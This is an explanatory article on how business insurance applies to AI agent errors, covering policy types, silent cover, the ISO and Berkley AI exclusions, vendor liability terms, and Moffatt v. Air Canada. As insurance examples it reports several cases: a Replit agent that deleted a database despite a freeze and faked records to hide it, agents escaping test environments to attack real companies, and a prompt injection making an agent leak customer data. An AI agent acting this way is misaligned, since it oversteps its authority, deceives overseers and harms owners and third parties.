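# Insurance for errors by AI agents: new policies and new exclusions

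## How business insurance works, and who pays when an AI agent errs

Insurance for errors by AI agents covers losses caused by mistakes an AI system makes while acting for a business. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds or changing files, with little or no human approval of each step. By March 2026, Armilla, Munich Re, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and a few other specialists were selling policies that explicitly cover AI errors, while many larger insurers were asking US state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of these requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper that cites an April 2026 report by the news site The Information. Approval allows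 an insurer to use the exclusion but does not require it to.

### What a policy promises, and who stands behind it

A business pays its insurer a premium, usually for a year of cover, and the insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of loss up to a limit. The business pays the first part of each loss itself, called the retention. With a retention of $25,000 and a limit of $1 million, a business facing a $300,000 loss pays $25,000 and its insurer pays the other $275,000. The business would pay all of a $700 loss itself. The insurer may also set a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss, such as $100,000 for restoring data.

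A first-party loss is the business's own, such as the cost of rebuilding a database or the income lost while its systems are down. A third-party loss is what the business owes someone else, and the insurer usually pays for the lawyers as well as the damages. One mistake can cause both. If an agent deletes a client's records, its owner has to pay for the repair and may well be sued.

Which policy covers an error depends on timing. Occurrence cover pays for injury or damage that happens during the policy period, even if the claim arrives years later. Claims-made cover pays for claims that arrive during the policy period, though it often excludes errors made before a set date. The textbook chapter *Commercial General Liability Policy and Commercial Umbrella Liability Policy* traces the claims-made form to asbestos, where insurers had to pay for injuries under policies they had sold some thirty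 years before. Most policies for professional mistakes, cyber incidents and management decisions are claims-made. So if an agent makes an error in 2026 and the customer makes a claim in 2027, the 2027 policy normally applies, including any AI exclusion the insurer added at renewal.

Business insurance can involve several firms. A broker acts for the buyer, finds insurers and negotiates the wording. The insurer carries the risk. A managing general agent designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers. At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which separate syndicates take shares of a risk, the equivalent firm is called a coverholder. The company named on a new AI policy may therefore not be the one whose capital pays the claim. A reinsurer takes on part of the insurer's risk in return for a premium. Munich Re is chiefly a reinsurer. According to CSIS, the wording of reinsurance contracts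 is one of the places where the rules for business use of AI are taking shape. This wording matters because an insurer whose reinsurers refuse AI losses has to bear all of those losses itself, and may prefer to refuse them too.

### The policies a business already holds

Every policy has an insuring agreement, the clause that states what the insurer will pay for. Insurance Journal (2016) advises reading this clause first, because cover can never be broader than it. Exclusions can only narrow the cover, so a loss outside the insuring agreement isn't covered even if no exclusion applies to it.

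Nearly every US business buys a commercial general liability (CGL) policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of the data company Verisk, has been the main author of its wording since 1973, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* (2025). The current form, CG 00 01, is the most widely used in the country, and Argo Group's *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020) says many insurers base their own versions on it. A CGL policy is normally an occurrence policy. It has three parts, but the third, Coverage C, pays small medical bills and hardly matters here.

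Coverage A pays when the business is liable for bodily injury or property damage, such as when its delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a set of named wrongs that includes defamation, wrongful eviction and some invasions of privacy. PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Coverage Form* (2008) explains that these wrongs often involve no bodily injury or damage to tangible property. Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, is suing Google because Google's AI search summaries falsely named the company as a defendant in a legal case, which led a customer to cancel a contract. An ordinary business facing that kind of suit would seek payment under Coverage B.

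Most mistakes by office software cost somebody money but don't physically injure or defame anyone. A business needs errors and omissions (E&O) cover, also called professional liability, for such mistakes. It pays for financial loss that the business causes to clients through faulty services or technology. Accountants, consultants and software companies usually have this cover, but a shop may well not.

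Cyber insurance developed in response to data breaches and attacks. It typically covers break-in investigations, data restoration, income lost during an outage and privacy claims. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, considers it the most stable source of cover for AI risks currently, but notes that insurers did not design it to cover liability for what an AI system says or produces. Some cyber claims already involve chatbots. Andrews reports that the insurer Coalition found them in 5 percent of web privacy claims, which is at most ten cases because the study covered fewer than 200 claims in total. The complaint in these cases was that the chatbot's supplier had intercepted conversations without consent, not that the chatbot had given a wrong answer.

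Directors and officers (D&O) insurance protects a company's leaders, and often the company, against suits over how they ran it. A suit by investors who say that management exaggerated the company's AI capabilities would fall under D&O insurance. Employment practices liability insurance covers claims such as discrimination, including discrimination by an automated hiring tool. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, a note to policyholders from the law firm Jones Day, gives both examples. Crime insurance pays for theft, forgery and fraudulent transfers of money. Businesses buy it to guard against frauds like the one at the engineering firm Arup, where a scammer used deepfake videos of colleagues to persuade an employee to pay out millions. Crime insurance generally requires a crime, so it generally wouldn't cover the loss when an AI agent wires money to the wrong account by mistake.

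Which of these policies applies depends on what the injured person alleges. Fenwick stresses that the presence of AI does not settle the question, since one AI system could lead to both an E&O claim from a client and an employment claim from a job applicant. Insurance lawyers are unsure about some of the boundaries. Thomas Bentz of the law firm Holland & Knight told Andrews that "where these claims fit is still kind of being figured out". He said bodily injury caused by an AI program might fall under either general liability or cyber.

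### Filed forms and surplus lines

In the United States, each state regulates insurance through a commissioner or similar official. An insurer with a state's full license is called an admitted insurer. For most business policies, an admitted insurer must file its wording and rates with the state, which can object to terms it finds unfair or misleading. Some states approve the wording before it is used, while others review it afterward.

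Standard forms save insurers from drafting their own wording for fifty states. ISO drafts and files a wording that hundreds of insurers can then adopt. Common wording also lets insurers pool their claims data, since "property damage" means the same at each company, and it lets courts settle what a phrase means for everyone. Standard forms also help exclusions spread. ISO introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in January 2026, and Jones Day expects potentially widespread adoption because insurers rely so heavily on ISO forms. An insurer adds such a change through an endorsement, a form attached to the policy that adds or removes cover. Admitted insurers have to file endorsements too, which is why it was possible to count the requests to exclude AI.

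Surplus-lines insurers, also called nonadmitted insurers, are generally free of regulation of their rates and policy forms, according to guidance from the NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners. But their customers have no protection from the state guaranty fund, which pays claims when an admitted insurer becomes insolvent. States therefore treat this market as a fallback. In California, a broker must usually document a search of the admitted market first, and the buyer must sign a form acknowledging that no guaranty fund applies, according to the Surplus Line Association of California's *Primer on the Non-Admitted Market*. Some specialty lines and commercial buyers are exempt.

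New kinds of risk tend to be insured first in the surplus-lines market. According to *What is Surplus Lines*, from the sector's trade association, WSIA, the market's typical business includes unique risks for which admitted insurers have no filed form or rate. An AI agent's mistakes fit that description well. Lloyd's syndicates also reach American buyers largely through this market. A surplus-lines insurer can write a new AI policy without waiting for fifty state regulators, but it can add an AI exclusion just as quickly, and counts of state filings will miss that exclusion.

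### Why the deploying business usually pays

Software is not a legal person and has no money of its own, so someone who loses money because of an AI agent's mistake will normally seek compensation from the business that deployed it. The best-known case is a small one from Canada.

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. While booking a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveler who had already flown could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did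 not pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's misleading answer and lost money. Rivers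 awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The case supports less than people cite it for. It is a tribunal ruling rather than a court decision, as Business Law Today points out, and it does not bind other tribunals. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling concerns automated answers in general, not generative AI specifically. The airline also claimed that its contract terms protected it but failed to produce them. A company with a clear disclaimer and competent legal representation might do better. Moffatt also had to prove carelessness, which will be harder against a business that tested its system well. Even so, a court seems unlikely to accept another company's argument that its chatbot is a "separate entity". Air Canada's chatbot only described refunds, and a business would find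 it even harder to disown the result if its agent could pay them itself.

The sum would fall far below a typical retention, and the airline surely spent more on staff time. A business would want insurance against the same error being repeated across many customers. If the same wrong answer had gone to 5,000 customers and caused each the same loss, the damages would have come to about C$3.25 million. How much of that an insurer would pay depends partly on whether the policy treats the 5,000 complaints as one claim with one retention or as thousands of separate claims, each below the retention.

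### What AI vendors' contracts leave with the customer

A business that has paid for an AI agent's mistake may want to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI, but standard contracts make that difficult.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its Claude models, limit each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude damages for lost profits, revenue and data. Anthropic provides outputs "as is", and the customer must judge whether they suit its purpose, including whether a human should review them. Anthropic promises to defend customers against outside claims (an indemnity) only in intellectual property cases. If someone sues a customer because Claude's output allegedly infringes their rights, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment, with exceptions. The 12-month limit does not apply to this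 indemnity.

OpenAI's services agreement is similar. Its 2025 version limits total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, except in cases such as gross negligence or willful misconduct. The version dated January 1, 2026 keeps that limit, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a contract-monitoring service. The indemnity again covers intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions that its agentic features take on their behalf, for any transactions, and for supervising the work in proportion to its possible consequences.

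Suppose a retailer pays its AI vendor $40,000 a year and its agent wrongly issues $500,000 in refunds. Under terms like these, the retailer could recover at most $40,000, or 8 percent of the loss. To recover even that, it would have to show that the vendor had broken the contract or was otherwise at fault, which is hard when the contract says that outputs may be wrong.

Contracts can also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company whose customers build telephone agents, limits its own liability to the greater of $100 or 12 months' payments in its standard terms for customers outside Europe (ElevenLabs, 2026). ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026) require the customer to indemnify the company against any claim relating to an agent the customer has built. OpenAI has a similar requirement for claims relating to a customer's application. If an injured person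 sues the vendor instead of the retailer, the retailer may therefore still have to pay. Anthropic's requirement is narrower and covers claims about the customer's own data or forbidden uses.

Olga Mack, an affiliate of Stanford's CodeX center for law and technology, used data from the contract-rating firm TermScout to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary online software. Mack found in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their liability, compared with 81 percent in the wider market. The gap is larger for warranties. Only 17 percent of the AI contracts promised that the product would perform as its documentation describes, compared with 42 percent of ordinary ones. Only a third of the AI contracts offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, so Anthropic and OpenAI are more generous than most on that point. Mack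 does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample, so the percentages are best treated as rough. Large customers can also negotiate their own terms, which seldom become public.

### Silent, affirmative and excluded cover

Because the business can collect little from the vendor, it turns to its own insurance. Suppose a retailer's AI customer-service agent promises refunds that the company never authorized. The retailer refuses to honor them, customers sue on the same grounds as Moffatt, and the retailer loses. It has an E&O policy that covers negligent mistakes in its services to customers.

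If that policy never mentions AI, any cover is what Fenwick calls "silent AI", meaning that the policy covers AI risks implicitly because nothing in it excludes them. The retailer would argue that a negligent mistake should be treated the same whether a clerk or a program made it, and it might well succeed. Daniel Woods, a researcher at Coalition, told Andrews that businesses may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot outputs under E&O cover. But the insurer never deliberately priced this risk and may dispute the claim, and the retailer will find out whether it is covered only after the loss.

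With affirmative cover, the insurer names the AI loss in the policy and specifies when it will pay. The retailer's policy might include an endorsement covering wrong answers from an AI customer-service agent, up to a sublimit and on certain conditions. This removes much of the doubt about what is covered, but Fenwick warns that it can also narrow the cover if the insurer ends up paying only for the situations listed.

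An exclusion removes a loss from a policy's coverage. The insurer Berkley has written one for D&O and E&O policies that applies to losses arising from almost any use of AI. If the retailer's policy had that endorsement, the retailer would probably have to pay for the refunds itself. ISO's exclusion attaches to the CGL policy. That policy would not have paid for the refunds even without the exclusion, because a broken promise of a refund injures nobody, damages no property and is not among the wrongs that Coverage B lists.

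## Which agent losses existing policies cover

A policy that never mentions AI can still pay for an AI agent's mistake if the loss meets the policy's ordinary conditions. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, two law professors, Abraham and Sharkey (2026), predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover it without mentioning AI. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide for corporate buyers from one of the world's largest insurers, likewise treats AI as a multiplier of familiar losses such as privacy breaches and negligent advice. For each of twenty kinds of AI incident, the guide lists the policy likely to pay and the point on which the insurer and policyholder are likely to disagree. It also advises buyers to assume some ambiguity, which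 is sensible because existing policies fit less well as agents do more on their own.

### False information given to a customer

Suppose a software company's AI support agent tells a client that an update will preserve its old records, but the client installs the update and loses them. The company's errors and omissions (E&O) policy would most likely cover the loss. For the policy to pay, the client has to demand compensation during the policy period and allege that the company provided its services carelessly. Chubb also puts this kind of loss under E&O and expects general liability insurance to pay only rarely.

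The insurer's best ground for refusing the claim is the definition of "professional services", because an E&O policy covers only the services it describes. If the description is "software development and support", the agent's answer fits. A furniture shop that bought E&O cover for its interior design service would have more trouble claiming for a wrong answer about delivery dates. Chubb also expects arguments over whether the customer relied on the AI's answer. But a weak case for reliance also helps the business defend itself against the customer, and the insurer would normally pay for that defence.

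An AI agent's mistaken promises are harder to insure than its factual errors. A February 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla gives the example of a chatbot that makes incorrect warranty commitments without any security breach. According to Araullo's summary in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (2026), such a loss falls outside the traditional triggers of both cyber and liability policies.

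Suppose the chatbot promises 400 customers a five-year warranty on a product that comes with two years, and the extra repairs cost $900 per customer, or $360,000 in total. If the company keeps the promise to preserve goodwill, nobody has made a claim against it, and the E&O insurer will regard the repairs as a cost of doing business. If the company refuses and customers sue, the insurer may point to an exclusion for guarantees and contractual promises, which many E&O policies contain. But not every such case falls "outside" E&O insurance, because a customer who alleges a careless misstatement, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, is alleging the kind of wrong it exists to cover. Armilla sells policies that fill this gap, so it has a reason to describe the gap as wide.

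### Data leaked by a hijacked agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. For example, a support agent with access to customer accounts might read a message telling it to send out other customers' addresses, and send them.

Cyber insurance is the obvious policy for this loss, and it usually has more than one trigger. One is a privacy event, which means that personal data reached someone who should not have it. Another is a security failure, which means, roughly, that someone got into the business's systems without permission or planted malicious code there. The leak of the addresses fits the first definition well, since that definition depends on where the data ended up. It is less clear that the leak fits the second, because the attacker never logged in, the message came through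 a channel open to anybody, and the agent had permission to read the accounts. An insurer could also argue that a sentence in plain English is not malicious code.

The difference affects how much the insurer pays. Privacy cover typically pays for notifying customers and answering their claims, while cover for lost income and damaged data often requires a security failure. Chubb expects disputes over whether the policy covers "computer malicious acts" and whether it includes privacy liability. It suggests buyers ask their insurer which words in the policy would cover a prompt injection.

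Coverage is less doubtful for a more ordinary intrusion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack on the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, which has more than 40,000 users. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in the platform and within two hours could read and alter its database, including the instructions that governed the AI. If the attackers had used that access to make McKinsey's AI leak data, the intrusion would probably have satisfied a security trigger.

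Some insurers have partly clarified whether they cover AI losses. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, Coalition added an endorsement in March 2024 that explicitly covers both AI-related computer security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes. It does not cover faulty AI outputs in general.

Business clients whose data was leaked may also sue over poor service, which brings in the E&O policy. Each insurer then has a reason to argue that the other should pay first. Chubb attributes many disputes involving insured businesses to this kind of uncertainty. A business that notifies only one insurer could also miss the deadline for reporting the claim to the other, since both policies are normally claims-made.

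### A costly action taken with proper access

Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Both agents used access that people had given them, and neither loss involved a break-in.

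A business that loses a database this way will probably try its cyber policy first, since it covers data restoration and income lost while systems are down. According to a Reuters report of August 28, carried by Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack taking down a server. An agent can cause the same damage without such an event. Lost income is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, so a business that cannot show a security event may lose most of its cover.

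Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told Reuters that some losses caused by agents will "absolutely fall within cyber policies". He said the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". In the report's example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent instead exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. This looks like a data breach, and a policy with a broad privacy trigger might cover the exposed data. But there was no hacker, and the agent may have had permission to be in the network at the start.

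#### "User", "employee" and "security event"

Coverage in such a case can depend on a few definitions that insurers wrote with people in mind. Suppose a policy defines a security event as access by an outsider, or by an authorized user who goes beyond what the business allowed. If "user" can include software, the agent resembles an employee who opens files he has no right to see, and the insurer pays. If "user" means a human being, the insurer can argue that no security event took place, because the company's own software ran with the company's permissions.

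The word "employee" can also leave it unclear whether a policy covers an agent's error. Some policies cover unintentional outages, often under the name "system failure", and some of these extend to accidents by staff. Cover for "accidental deletion by an employee" would not clearly apply to a deletion by an agent. The same problem arises under crime policies when a fraudster sends an agent a fake invoice. Many of these policies describe a fraud that misleads an employee, and an insurer could argue that the fraudster misled only a program. A policyholder may therefore want its agent to count as an employee under one clause and as an unauthorized intruder under another. Wording that covers any unintended outage, whatever the cause, avoids most of this argument and would give the owner of a deleted database a fair chance of being paid.

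Coverage for a payment error depends on whose money the agent lost. If an accounting firm's agent sends a client's $80,000 to the wrong account, the client will claim against the firm, and the firm's E&O policy should apply. If a retailer's agent sends the retailer's own $80,000 to the wrong supplier, no third party has a claim, and Chubb confirms that many crime policies do not cover pure error. A retailer with such a policy will have to ask the supplier to return the money.

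Some losses have no obvious policy to cover them. If an AI purchasing agent follows its instructions and buys $600,000 of stock that nobody wants, the business has lost money through a bad decision. Reuters found that some insurers may classify a costly autonomous decision as a non-cyber event if the agent acted as designed, and that some in the industry are discussing targeted exclusions for the resulting liability. An exclusion would hardly change anything for the unwanted stock, because insurers do not normally pay for a human buyer's poor judgment either.

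Even where the policy wording is favorable, the business has to show what happened. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society article, a thin audit trail complicated efforts to reconstruct what OpenClaw had done and why. When agents control physical equipment, an insurer may not realize that software was involved, a possibility Verisk raised in Intelligent Insurer's *AI agents could create an ‘invisible cyber’ challenge for insurers* (2026). For instance, a property insurer might pay for an overheated machine as a mechanical breakdown and never learn that an agent had changed its settings.

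### An agent that enters another company's systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked real companies' systems without direct human instruction. Reuters found no reported damage. But after an incident like this, both the business whose systems the agent entered and the business running the agent could have an insurance claim.

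A company whose systems an AI agent entered without permission would turn to its own cyber policy. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* argues that most current policy wordings require either an unauthorized human actor or malicious code deployed by a human attacker. An agent acting on its own during a test does not clearly meet either condition. The AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agent entered, has cyber insurance but had not publicly disclosed a claim.

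An insurer that refused to pay on this ground would be reading the policy strictly. US courts generally read ambiguous wording against the insurer that drafted it, and the victim plainly gave no permission. If the policy covers "unauthorized access" without specifying by whom, the victim has a strong case. If it specifies access by "a person", the victim would have to argue that the people running the test were responsible for the access, which is plausible but less certain.

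The business that ran the agent is in a weaker position. E&O insurance mainly covers claims by clients over services, and the victim here is not a client. A commercial general liability (CGL) policy is unlikely to help, because the standard form does not count electronic data as tangible property. The liability part of the business's cyber policy is more likely to help. It often covers harm that spreads from the policyholder's network to other people's, but usually only if the policyholder's security failed. Whether an agent's escape counts as a security failure is debatable. The business would say that its containment of the agent failed, while the insurer might answer that nobody had attacked the business's network.

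The insurer might also invoke an exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing. *When AI goes off-script*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, says OpenAI's agent broke in because that was the most efficient route to its assigned objective, not because it malfunctioned. Trout and colleagues ask whether harm that an agent causes against its developer's wishes triggers exclusions, and conclude that traditional policies don't adequately address the question. The policyholder could reasonably reply that such exclusions normally concern the intentions of the insured business and its people, and that running a risky test with poor containment was careless, which liability insurance is meant to cover.

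Few businesses test an AI's hacking skills, but the coverage questions would be much the same in a more likely case, such as an AI purchasing agent that finds a supplier's password in an old email and uses it to look up prices.

### What cyber insurers are changing

According to the Reuters report, which draws on analysts and eight executives at major companies, cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing language applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. The report names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their cyber wording. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognized that it was important to keep offering a product for such events. Beazley said that its customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it is developing new coverage.

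Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, said that "AI is treated as a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". QBE's cyber policy still covers losses from an AI-related event if the event leads to a conventional cyber incident. A hijacked agent that leaks customer data would probably meet that condition. An agent that deletes its owner's database with its owner's permissions might not, because nothing unusual happened except the agent's own mistake. QBE could therefore hold this view and still refuse to cover Ramakrishnan's harder cases. People who sell cyber insurance also have an interest in reassuring their customers, so the direction of the changes is clearer than the amount of extra cover they provide.

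An insurer can also cover AI losses but limit what it pays for them. The insurance broker Assured (2026) noted on April 24 that the Financial Times had reported insurers introducing sublimits for certain AI-related risks. If a business has a $5 million cyber policy with a $250,000 AI sublimit and suffers a $2 million AI loss, it collects at most $250,000 and bears at least $1.75 million itself.

Sublimits that do not mention AI can have the same effect. Chubb tells buyers to ask about existing caps on social engineering fraud, privacy regulation, intellectual property and technology errors, any of which might apply to a claim involving AI. New endorsements need the same check, because Trout and colleagues report that insurers often attach sublimits to the AI cover they add to existing policies.

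### How much of the cover is silent

According to the most widely quoted figure on silent cover, which appears in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. The study places this exposure mainly in cyber, directors and officers, general liability and technology E&O policies. Several news reports, including Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, presented the figure as the study's own finding.

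Trout and colleagues took the figure from a fact sheet by the broker Aon, three of whose employees are among the study's co-authors. Where they give the figure, they do not explain how Aon calculated it or whether "exposure" means policy limits, expected losses or something else. They also date it three months after December 31, 2025, when, according to their bibliography, they consulted the fact sheet. The figure is too poorly explained to support any precise conclusion. The general claim is still easy to believe, since most of the exposure almost has to be in older policies when dedicated AI policies are few and small and exclusions are recent.

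AIUC, which led the study, certifies and insures AI agents, so it benefits if businesses lose confidence in their existing policies. Some industry figures call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The study has a long list of co-authors, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and four people from QBE, but it states that each contributed to or reviewed one or more sections and does not necessarily endorse every claim.

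Trout and colleagues argue that when silent cover spreads AI losses across several kinds of policy, an insurer can't easily tell which claims involved AI or which customers are adding to its risk, and no team builds up experience with these losses. Nearly half of the Lloyd's market underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues concede that careful underwriters may have chosen better customers, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. They want regulators and the Lloyd's market to set a date by which insurers must end silent AI cover.

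Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares silent AI risks to "silent cyber" a decade ago, when insurers discovered that their traditional policies included cyber cover they had not intended or priced.

In September, a second study, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* from the research organization RAND, reached a similar conclusion. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined AI incident databases, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings with state regulators. Hinton reports that they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI, those that cover it by name and those that have said nothing about it, and found that the last group was the largest. In their view, silence leaves cover possible but makes disputes more likely.

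RAND's evidence has limits too. The researchers could use filings to identify insurers that exclude AI, but they inferred which insurers were silent by elimination. The filings leave out surplus-lines policies, and an insurer can be silent in one kind of policy and explicit in another. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Romanosky is a co-author of both. According to research by the broker Willis, which Rosanes cites, professional liability insurers moved from silence toward either explicit AI terms or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026, which suggests that at least one market is changing faster.

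Abraham and Sharkey's optimism is most convincing for liability, which is their subject. A customer who loses money because of a wrong answer can make the kind of claim that E&O insurers have handled for decades. Their argument is less reassuring for a business whose own agent has deleted its database, because that business needs a first-party policy with a trigger that fits the loss.

Court decisions could settle some of these questions, but most of the lawsuits so far are about other issues. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 concerned alleged intellectual property violations or improper training by AI developers. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, cited by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said that businesses they insure had already suffered losses linked to AI.

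## What the AI exclusions say

The AI exclusion that ISO wrote for commercial general liability (CGL) policies is very short, with one sentence for each part of the cover and a one-sentence definition. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a longer one for management and professional policies, with four numbered parts and nine lettered examples. ISO's exclusion applies to injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, while Berkley's applies to the purely financial losses that an AI agent is more likely to cause.

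### The ISO forms

Insurers asked for a way to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by the Big "I", the US association of independent insurance agents. Verisk's ISO unit responded with three optional endorsements for use from January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reprints all three.

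The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A) and personal and advertising injury (Coverage B) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 does the same for Coverage B only, so a business with that form still has cover if AI contributes to a physical injury.

CG 35 08 concerns products and completed operations, meaning harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished. Its text, in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), amends a separate policy part that only some businesses buy. An ordinary CGL policy insures finished work under Coverage A, so a builder with CG 40 47 has lost that cover for AI-related harm even without CG 35 08. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, instead presents CG 35 08 as the form that affects builders after a job closes.

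All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is "trained on data" and has the ability "to create content or responses". The definition gives a non-exhaustive list of examples: text, images, audio, video and code. Big "I" reports that Verisk based the definition on existing ones from government sources and the NAIC.

The wording lacks several limits that a buyer might expect. It does not require the policyholder to have used the AI. In a guide for construction companies, the broker Gallagher warns that the exclusion may apply when a vendor or consultant brings AI into a project. The wording also sets no minimum share of the work that AI must have done and makes no exception for output that a person checked.

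The AI exclusions lack two provisions that appear in the new assault and human trafficking exclusions that ISO filed with them, and this may help policyholders. The assault and trafficking exclusions apply to "alleged" as well as actual conduct, and they separately exclude careless hiring, training and supervision of the offender. If a claimant wrongly alleges that a chatbot wrote a defamatory leaflet, the policyholder can argue that the AI exclusion does not apply because a human wrote the leaflet. The policyholder can also argue that ISO knew how to exclude careless supervision and chose not to do so for AI. That argument is weaker, because an injury that follows from badly supervised AI may still "arise out of" the AI.

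PropertyCasualty360's analysis says the forms clarify that ISO's general liability program was never written with this exposure in mind, but it also says that attaching one will generally reduce cover. An endorsement can only reduce cover that already existed, so a business whose policy has no AI exclusion could cite the second statement as evidence that its policy covers AI-related injuries, though a court would start with the policy's wording.

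Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that reviewed state filings, counted six ISO forms, but Rosanes describes only the three above. The others are probably versions for umbrella policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath. PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker* (2025) shows that ISO released umbrella endorsements alongside the general liability ones, with the same January 2026 edition date. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* confirms that generative AI endorsements were filed for several lines of business that year, but doesn't give form numbers. If a business has a $1 million CGL policy without an AI exclusion and a $5 million umbrella policy with one, it has $1 million of cover for an AI-related injury, compared with $6 million for other injuries.

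Verisk also planned to offer a generative AI exclusion for farm policies and for businessowners policies, the packages of property and liability cover that many small firms buy. It expected to file the businessowners exclusion in the second half of 2026.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

Berkley introduced its exclusion in 2025 for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies. Fiduciary policies protect the people who run employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, gives the full text. The exclusion removes coverage for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" four kinds of thing.

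The first is "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". The word "alleged" gives the insurer a reason to refuse a claim as soon as the claimant blames AI, even if the company can show that its staff did the work without AI.

Some of the examples under this heading apply to businesses that use no AI. One is a failure to detect content that somebody else made with AI. Suppose an accounting firm relies on bank statements that a client's manager forged with an image generator, and a lender who lost money sues the firm. The firm did not use AI, but its E&O insurer could still refuse to pay. Another is inadequate or missing AI policies, procedures or training, so a company could lose cover because it supervised its AI badly or never made rules for AI. The exclusion also extends to any product or service "incorporating" AI that the company sells or uses,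 which would now include much office software.

The example closest to an AI agent's mistakes is a promise or representation by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". Moffatt's claim against Air Canada would fall within it. The clause does not require the chatbot to use AI, so Berkley might try to apply it to a scripted chatbot. The policyholder could answer that the clause appears in a list of examples of AI use, and that a fixed script isn't AI.

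The second part of the exclusion removes coverage for claims over a company's statements about AI. It would apply to investor suits alleging that management exaggerated the company's AI capabilities, which National Law Review considers a likely first use of the exclusion. It also applies to statements about threats from competitors' AI, so if directors assured investors that those threats posed no danger and the share price later collapsed, their D&O insurer could refuse the resulting claims. The third part removes coverage for violations of AI laws, and the fourth for demands or orders that the company investigate or respond to AI risks.

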